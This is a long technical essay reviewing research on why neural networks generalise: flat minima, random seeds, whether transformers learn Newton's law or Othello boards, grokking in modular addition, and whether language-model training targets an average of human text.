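But flatness is a property of the weights, and weights at a flat minimum can compute the same function as weights at a sharp one. Take the model f(x) = u·v·x and the loss ½(uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x. The largest curvature of the loss at these settings is u² + v², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 can settle at the first but not the second, even though the function is the same. ReLU networks also allow weights to be rescaled between layers without changing the function. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes this objection,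 which Dinh and co-authors raised, and concludes that it casts serious doubt on flatness as a predictor of generalisation.

One could answer it by using a measure of flatness that rescaling does not affect, but there is other evidence against the link:

- *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that methods designed to find flat minima can generalise poorly even on smooth convex problems that have a perfect solution.
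- Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found in large experiments that weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation.
- Vasudeva and colleagues cite work in which Adam reached sharper minima than SGD, although Adam did better on their datasets with misleading features.

Parity is another counterexample, because Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that any transformer that computes it on long inputs is at a sharp minimum. A preference for flat minima would therefore lead training away from the correct function. Flatness may still be a useful guide for comparing similar networks on similar data.

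The effect of batch noise also depends on whether training repeats its data. Vyas and colleagues trained image networks and GPT-2-small, an early language model, with different batch sizes. When the data repeated, large batches lowered the loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. When each example appeared only once, larger batches gave a lower loss throughout training, for the same number of steps. Language model pretraining has usually been close to this second case, with little repeated data.

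Vyas and colleagues then switched from small to large batches partway through training on fresh data. The loss dropped quickly, then followed the curve of a network trained with large batches from the start, but with a delay. The two networks' functions also became similar. They conclude that batch noise slows training without changing the path it takes. Weight decay still improved the loss in some of these runs, so the result does not show that implicit and explicit preferences stop mattering on fresh data. The experiment also compares networks by number of steps. Small batches can still take less computation overall, since each step takes less.

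### Random seeds

A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on the standard test was between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

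D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many functions that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the BERT models, one that used grammar and one that mostly checked whether the sentences shared words. The two groups lay in separate basins of the loss.

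Small differences in test scores between seeds are usually much weaker evidence that one model is better than another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT model on a different task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of test examples. Most of the variation came from which examples in the limited test set each model happened to get right. For the larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were worse. The chance selection of test examples cannot explain a range of 66 points either.

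Seeds seem to matter less for the average scores of language models trained from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models in the 3-billion size class averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks, but differed by up to 1.6 points on a test of grammar.

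Models with equal scores can still compute different functions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of only 0.008 in the loss of 300-million-weight models trained with different seeds. But combining the predictions of several such models lowered the loss, which could not happen if they all gave the same probabilities. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of this benefit.

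*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds during training. The models' predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged, and then slowly converged again in all but the smallest models. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. The models agreed more on common words and function words like "the" than on rare words and content words like nouns.

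Models that give similar predictions can respond differently to further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified each city by a code and gave no coordinates. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median accuracy on new examples of this kind was 89%, but on examples that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models.

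Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would do well on the mixed examples. Fifteen of the 278 models scored at least 30% on them, and only two of those fifteen were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as expected by chance. Neither the starting weights nor the data order was good or bad by itself. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, the scores of the original runs did not predict the new model's score.

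They traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, giving the network the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one before and during fine-tuning. Copying the good model's internal representation raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Copying its next-token probabilities brought their predictions closer to the good model's but left their accuracy on mixed examples at about 7%.

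Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with two sizes of Pythia model trained on ordinary text. For the model with 160 million weights, copying the representation of a better seed raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3% on questions that combine two facts. This worked only with representations from the deep layers, and copying those from the early layers had no effect.

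## When its predictions are accurate, has a network found the rule behind the data?

A network can predict planetary orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law of gravity. Astronomers once did the same. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

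F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned anything like it.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the distance from the earth to the sun, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions a hundred steps ahead.

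### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states together with a rule for working out the state from the input. In the board game Othello, for instance, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board. Their inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. With a finite number of states, it works as follows:

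1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 input sequences and label each according to its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same trained weights each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

If the network extrapolates from the state, it always makes the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same state. It often makes different predictions for sequences that lead to different states, because their labels are independent.

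The state of an orbit is made up of masses, relative positions and velocities, which are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used labels for the orbits that were linear functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states.

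### Five formulas for gravity

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, although an oracle that only looked up the two most similar states did well.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to five samples of 1,000 predictions. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

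Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but the formulas don't justify that conclusion. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. The search for a short formula probably gave a different answer for each sample because no short formula fits that function well. The result still shows that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

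The oracle also had the advantage of receiving each planet's mass as an input. The transformer could not infer this mass from the positions, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on it. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two labelled points from every test orbit. They also avoided the problem in two other experiments. In one, they scaled the forces in our own solar system so that the largest in each orbit was 1. In the other, they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, so that each visibly moved the other. The predicted forces were wrong in both, so the missing mass cannot be the whole explanation.

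### Getting the force back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones. In the trained network of Vafa and colleagues, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its bin's numbers explained only 86% of the variance. Newton's law depends on distances, which are hard to compute when coordinates are represented this inaccurately. In a simpler task with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variance is proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. A network with ten times as many bins therefore needs about 14 times as much data to keep that share the same.

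They made three changes:

- They gave the network the coordinates themselves instead of bins.
- They added random noise to the earlier positions during training. Without it, small errors built up and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They let the network see only the last two positions instead of up to a hundred.

The last change brought out the force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

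next position = 2·p − q − Δt²·GM·p/|p|³

where p is the current position relative to the sun, q is the one before and M is the sun's mass. The terms 2p − q continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term is the sun's pull. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the pull shifts the planet by 0.04 per step. Two points are too few to draw the ellipse, so a network that sees only two has good reason to compute the pull.

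Liu and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which look for a linear formula that recovers a given quantity from the network's internal numbers.

| Positions the network sees | Variance explained, force | Variance explained, shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network that saw 100 positions predicted the orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. Both descriptions fit every orbit in the data. Their predictions would differ if, say, a second star passed by, but the data contained no such case.

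It is unclear how far this remedy extends. Liu and colleagues gave every orbit the same sun, so two positions were enough to determine the next one. Vafa and colleagues varied the suns' masses by up to a factor of ten. Two positions determine a planet's velocity but not its sun's pull, so a network would need at least three. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe, so they did not test whether their network would use the force in a new task.

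### Othello and positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to sequences of steps left and right along a line of two to five positions, and to 20 million games of Othello. The transformer's most probable next move was legal in every case on the line and in 99.9% of cases in Othello.

The probe's scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. On a line with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences the same way when they end at the same position, and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. For Othello, the researchers compared a transformer already trained on games with one that started the new tasks from random weights.

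| Othello test | Trained on games first | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: treats the same board alike | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Probe: tells different boards apart | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more pieces | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy: which half has more black pieces | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy: which colour has more pieces on the edge | 99.6% | 96.7% |

According to the probe, training on games did not help at all, but it greatly helped the network learn new tasks that depend on the board. One reason may be that the probe labels boards at random. A network that represents every square correctly and extrapolates smoothly gives similar boards similar predictions, which lowers its score for telling boards apart. The score for treating the same board alike is better evidence, because a network that used only the board would get a perfect score. The trained network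 did not get one, so its predictions evidently also depended on the order of the moves.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned another network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits the training task, which depends only on the next move. A transformer also rereads the whole game before each prediction, so it doesn't have to keep an exact board from one move to the next. But boards with the same legal moves probably have more squares in common, which could explain some of the difference between the scores.

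*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for an Othello network. Earlier researchers could read the board from a transformer's internal numbers, and a later analysis found many narrow rules behind this board representation. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. With enough such rules, a network can play legally almost all the time.

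### Grokking and modular addition

In modular arithmetic, small networks find a general method. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 = 97 + 1. The transformer reached 99% accuracy on its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% after about 79,000. Alethea Power and co-authors discovered this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

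In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113 after grokking. It treats the numbers as angles, like the hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2 o'clock. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113 for a few whole numbers k, and combines two angles α and β with the standard identity

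cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the chosen values of k. Every term is 1 when c is right. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 together, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Nanda and co-authors confirmed the method by removing individual frequencies from the network's activity. Its answers got worse only when they removed the ones it relied on.

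The network first fitted the training data with a memorised table and later found the general method. This reverses the usual order of learning simple functions before complex ones, at least if "simple" means having a short description rather than a low frequency.

Weight decay helps the network move from the table to the method. The method uses the same weights for every example, while a table needs separate weights for separate examples, so the method can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay keeps penalising large weights after the training loss has almost reached zero. But it isn't essential, as Sheppard and colleagues cite work in which grokking occurred without it, and even while the weights were growing.

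They also trained a small second network to compress and reconstruct the transformer's internal activity, and added a loss that penalises the transformer when the reconstruction is poor. Together with weight decay, this reduced the median number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, it reduced the number by a factor of more than 100 compared with a transformer that had neither. These figures count only the transformer's training steps, not the computation used to train the second network.

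Similar networks can learn different methods for the same sums. Ziqian Zhong and co-authors showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks add the two points on the circle instead of combining their angles. The direction of the sum is halfway between the two points, which for 9 and 5 is 7 o'clock. Doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. When the points are nearly opposite, their sum is close to zero and its direction is unreliable, so the network has to use other frequencies. Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and some networks used several at once.

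### Facts arranged as a map

The graph experiments of Noroozizadeh and colleagues are a different kind of case, because there is no rule behind the data. No connection in their graphs follows from the others, so a network has to memorise each one. It could give every point u an arbitrary code Φ(u) and store the connections in a separate matrix W, so that

score(u, v) = Φ(u)·WΦ(v)

is high only for connected pairs. This is a lookup table. As the path-finding results showed, the trained networks instead built a kind of map, with similar codes for nearby points. In the simplest version, the score is just Φ(u)·Φ(v).

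Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the obvious explanations and found evidence against each.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The path-finding task requires a map | A map also formed when they trained only on single connections |
| The network has no room for a table | With the points' codes frozen, the same small networks fitted the data with a table |
| A table is harder to find | On small graphs, gradient descent could find a table in two steps, while a map took about a hundred |
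| A map is more compact | For sparse graphs, a table needs at most twice as many bits, and at most twice the norm |

Their partial explanation comes from a simpler two-layer network that cannot include W. During training, its codes come to consist mainly of the top eigenvectors of the table of connections, which are the table's strongest patterns. If one pattern has strength 2 and another has strength 1, following the connections ten times makes the first 1,024 times as strong as the second. The strongest patterns therefore carry information about points that are far apart, including pairs that never occurred together in training. When the points form a ring, these patterns are a cosine and a sine wave, so the network places the points on a circle. The networks that add numbers modulo 113 use the same representation.

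The transformers' maps were less tidy than the two-layer network's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage. They do not know why training produces a map rather than a table, or whether the same happens with facts in ordinary text. A map can help the network answer questions it has never seen, but it may also lead the network to infer connections that do not exist.

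### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to produce tangled internal representations even when the outputs are perfect. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. They took the network behind a picture of a skull, replaced its weights with new random ones, and used SGD to train it to reproduce the picture, which it did with no visible difference.

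The two networks were very different inside. Most of the bred network's units showed left-right symmetric patterns, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the network trained with SGD, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call such representations fractured, because separate mechanisms do the same job, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes unrelated things.

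The pictures are convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Kumar and colleagues mention an older experiment in which the same kind of artificial evolution, aimed directly at a target picture, also produced bloated networks. The cause may be the pursuit of a fixed target rather than gradient descent. The people whose choices led to the skull had selected symmetric shapes long before anything looked like a skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness (2026)* replaced the people with AI models and obtained a skull network that was much less fractured than the SGD version, though its parts did not correspond neatly to features like the mouth or the eyes.

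Kumar and colleagues also tried other combinations of units, in case the right ones would make the tangle look orderly, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred skull still varied sensibly, but the SGD skull did not.

Architecture also affects how orderly a trained network is. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a bred network and trained the remaining weights with Adam, which gave partly symmetric units. They also obtained more orderly networks by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. Standard pruning to the same size did not make networks more orderly, and the best number of layers differed from picture to picture. To measure order, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still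 showed the same object. Weights that hardly affect the picture also raise this score, so it is only a rough guide. Sheppard and colleagues' added loss also made gradient-trained picture networks more regular, so gradient descent can find orderly solutions when something in the set-up favours them.

The training data covered every pixel, so the skull networks have no unseen inputs on which one could be right and the other wrong. The difference between them matters when someone changes the weights, for instance by further training. The models of cities that learned equally well but differed in later fine-tuning are better evidence that internal representations matter in this way.

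For large language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent answers as evidence, and some of those inconsistencies disappeared in later models. Nick Cammarata estimated in 2026 that roughly 90% of the units in an open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. His estimate is evidence against widespread entanglement, but it is weaker evidence about fracture, because many units could still do the same job separately.

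### What behaviour and internals can each establish

Predictions on the training task were close to perfect in all these cases, so accuracy cannot explain why only some networks found a general rule. One factor is whether the inputs preserve the quantities that the rule uses, which are lost when positions are given as arbitrary bin codes instead of coordinates. It also matters whether another description fits equally well, and whether anything still favours shared structure once the fit is good, as weight decay does in modular arithmetic. The graph networks built shared structure even without weight decay, so no single pressure explains every case.

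When the number of possible inputs is small, researchers can determine which function a network computes by testing every input. Division modulo 97, for example, has 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems. These tests cannot show whether the network combines angles or adds points, because both methods give the same answers. For orbits or games, nobody can test every input, and accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones.

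The inductive bias probe goes further because it tests what a network does with a new task. But its scores also depend on the fine-tuning. With 10 examples per task, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for treating identical boards alike and 0.36 for telling different boards apart. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. The probe also requires the researcher to propose a world model. A low score is evidence against that world model but doesn't show what the network uses instead.

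A linear probe can show that a network's internal numbers contain some quantity, but not that the network uses it. The result can also depend on how researchers describe the state. In earlier work on Othello, linear probes gave different results when researchers labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour. Researchers get stronger evidence that the network uses a quantity by removing or changing it and observing the effect on the output, as in the experiments on frequencies in modular addition. A complete account of the mechanism can also predict the network's answers to untested inputs. So far, researchers have produced such accounts mainly for small networks with simple tasks.

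## Is the target of language-model training an average of text?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a well-known version of the averaging claim in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024), an essay for *The New Yorker*. He describes art as the result of many choices. A 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so a program that writes the story has to fill in the rest. He writes that it can "take an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he equates with the least interesting choices possible. It can also imitate one particular writer, which he says makes the story derivative.

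Chiang's case against AI art could be right even if language models averaged nothing. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he argues that a writer's medium is sentences and that he does not know what a technology for controlling them better would look like. He also told Andrew Erickson in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025) that generative AI turns small inputs into big outputs, which dilutes the intention behind a work. The averaging claim, however, is about how the models work, so one can check it against the mathematics of training.

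### The mean and the distribution

Suppose a quantity is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a network has to predict it with a single number c. Under squared error, the average loss is ½c² + ½(10 − c)². This is smallest at c = 5, a value that never occurs.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If the next token in the training text is "0" half of the time and "10" the other half, a model that gives probability q to "0" and 1 − q to "10" has an average cross-entropy of −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = ½. A program that picks tokens with these probabilities writes "0" half of the time and "10" the other half, and never writes their average, "5".

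The same holds for any number of tokens. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next after some context, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The average cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y)·log q(y) = −Σ p(y)·log p(y) + Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y))

The first part, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the whole conditional distribution, including rare continuations. If one writer in a thousand would continue with a particular odd word, that word's target probability is 0.001.

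The conditional distribution can still be called an average. It is the mean of a set of lists, one for each occurrence of the context, with a 1 for the token that came next and a 0 for every other token. But this mean gives the frequency of each choice, whereas the 5 in the first example is the mean of the choices themselves.

### A mixture of writers

When many people have written the text, the conditional distribution is a mixture of theirs:

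p(y | x) = Σ g(i | x)·f_i(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, f_i(y | x) is the probability that writer i would continue it with y, and g(i | x) is the probability that writer i wrote x. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues use this formula in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) to study when a model can do better than the people it imitates.

The weights g depend heavily on the context. Suppose physicists write 10% of all texts, and a given opening is 99 times as likely to come from a physicist as from anyone else. The physicists' share of the weight is then

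(0.1 × 99) / (0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.9/10.8

or about 92%. If physicists would continue with "boson" half of the time and other people 1% of the time, the target gives "boson" a probability of 46%. An average over all writers, ignoring the context, would give it 6%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the physicists' share to 99.9%.

The weights on the writers also change as a program generates text, because each new token becomes part of the context. Suppose half of the writers would answer a prompt with "The king died" and the other half with "A queen laughed". Once the program has picked "The", all the weight is on the first group, so the next word is "king". The target never produces "The queen laughed", although a word-by-word blend could. Drawing a whole text from the mixture is the same as choosing one writer at random, with the weights the prompt implies,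 and letting that writer finish.

Averaging and imitation, which Chiang treats as two separate methods, are therefore the same procedure with different prompts. A prompt that identifies one writer puts nearly all the weight on that writer, while a vague prompt spreads the weight over many. A short prompt does leave most choices open, as Chiang says, but a model that matched the target exactly would make them as some plausible writer would. Its stories would be as varied as those of the people who might have written them. If most of those people would write something bland, most of the stories would be bland too.

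### Doing better than the writers

Imitating a mixture of sources seems to limit a model to their ability. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simplified case in which every expert is equally likely to have produced each example. The target is then the plain average of the experts' distributions, so the expected quality of an answer drawn from it is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

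Lowering the temperature can make a model play better than any of the players it learned from. A temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three chess players take turns making mistakes, so that in every position two of them find the best move and the third blunders. Each player is right two-thirds of the time, and so is a model that matches the mixture of their moves. At τ = 0.5, the odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and the model plays the best move 80% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the model almost always plays the move that most of the players would choose, which here is the best one. If two of the three players made the same mistake, a low temperature would make the model almost certain to repeat it.

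Zhang and colleagues tested this with real chess games. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next character in records of online games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

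Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, and by more than 5 in some. The share of its moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues stress that low temperature removes errors here, and that they found no evidence of ideas beyond those of a human expert.

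The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than carelessness. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. But with only three models, other explanations are hard to rule out. A network of this size that is never given the board position might not play much above 1500 whatever its training data.

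### Experts who know different things

The limit for plain mixtures also disappears when experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a physicist and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 50%. If the context puts 92% of the weight on the right specialist, the mixture scores 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 10%, or about 84%, without changing the temperature.

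For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a mixture can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)·(g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r_a and r_b are their expected scores on a question x, and E is the average over the test. On the whole, the expert who is better at a question must also be the one more likely to have written about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is better at every question and also more likely to have written about it, the condition holds, but the mixture still does worse than that expert.

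Abreu and colleagues tested three ways for a model to surpass its sources, using simulated experts who wrote about a large network of fictional facts:

- **Denoising.** Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always picked the most probable answer. Correct answers from different experts agree, while false ones are scattered over many alternatives. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.
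- **Selection.** Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas, and wrote more about those areas. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect. It fell when experts wrote more about things they did not know.
- **Generalisation.** Each question combined two facts that no single expert knew, such as someone's birthplace and the capital of that country. A larger model, with a billion weights, answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which names often occur together. Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it to over 60%.

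Writing down the intermediate answer turns the third task into the second, because some expert knows each step. Otherwise, the mixture of writers doesn't determine the answer, since such questions never occur in the training data. Abreu and colleagues attribute the correct answers to a simplicity bias, because combining two known facts is simpler than memorising every combination separately. That is plausible, but it explains the result by a bias in the learning set-up, not by the target.

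### What a finite corpus determines

The mixture of writers minimises the loss when text is unlimited. Real training uses a finite corpus, and its loss has a different minimum. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, splits the training loss into an entropy and a KL divergence as above, but with the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. The loss is lowest when, for every context in the corpus, the probability the model gives each token equals the fraction of times that token followed the context.

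These shares can be informative when the context is short. "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" in different places. Thrampoulidis considers it essentially impossible in practice for every context to have just one continuation. But a language model uses all the text so far, often thousands of tokens, and a context that long usually occurs only once, apart from copied passages. The token that came next then has an observed share of 100%, so a model that exactly minimized the loss would reproduce its training text.

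Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how much of the text preceding a token can be matched in a large corpus. They built an index of 360 billion tokens and compared it with new documents, after removing training documents that overlapped too much with the new ones. For each token in the new text, they looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the corpus. The median run was only six tokens. For more than half of the tokens, the longest matching run had just one continuation in the corpus.

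One lookup method finds the longest match for the context in its training text and predicts the next token from the frequencies of the tokens that followed it. On the training text, where the whole context is its own longest match, the method reproduces the observed frequencies and so reaches the minimum loss. On new text, it gave the correct token a probability above one-half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a method limited to the last four tokens. But when the match had only one recorded continuation, that continuation was wrong about a quarter of the time. In those cases the method gave the correct token a probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite.

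This method has the same training loss as one that recites the corpus in exactly the same way but gives sensible probabilities after every new context. Large models do not reach the exact minimum anyway, because their weights cannot store all the text. To predict what follows a context that occurs once or never, a network has to combine evidence from other contexts that it treats as similar, and the loss does not determine which contexts it treats that way.

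The majority vote in chess depends on this too. After about the sixteenth move, most positions occur only once in the data, so the data contains only one example of what to play in each. A model can benefit from a majority there only if it has learned to treat similar positions alike.

Thrampoulidis analyses gradient descent in a simple case, where a fixed list of numbers describes each context and training adjusts only the final layer. If these descriptions are rich enough for the loss to approach its minimum, the scores of tokens that did follow a context settle, relative to one another, at values that give the observed proportions. If "doctor" came next twice as often as "lawyer", its score ends up higher by log 2. The scores of tokens that never followed the context keep falling relative to the others, because no finite score gives a probability of exactly zero, and the weights grow in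 a direction that maximises a kind of margin. This extends the maximum-margin result to text, but the fixed descriptions already determine which contexts are alike, whereas training determines this too in a real network.

Even unlimited data would leave some behaviour almost undetermined. One example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. An earlier theory explains this with a mixture of sources, where each example shifts the weight towards the source that best fits the task. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently long prompts, another distribution can be arbitrarily close to such a mixture in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer. Such prompts are extremely rare in ordinary text. If they made up one text in a billion and a model's loss on each were 10 units too high, its average loss per text would rise by only 0.00000001.

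### Weighted sums over training examples

Another argument for the averaging view concerns the arithmetic inside a network rather than the loss. A blog post in Chiang's defence, Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel “average”*, calls language models "averaging machines" because they combine the words of a prompt in weighted sums. The attention step in a transformer does compute weighted averages, but the layers that process them can compute almost any function of them. For example, the average of two bits is 0, ½ or 1, and a small network can map these values to 0, 1 and 0, which gives the parity of the bits rather than their average.

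Domingos (2020) makes a more serious version of this claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine stores its training examples and answers a new query with a weighted sum over them. How much each example counts depends on its similarity to the query, which is measured by a fixed function called the kernel. Domingos argues that trained networks do essentially the same thing, and that their weights are "a superposition of the training examples".

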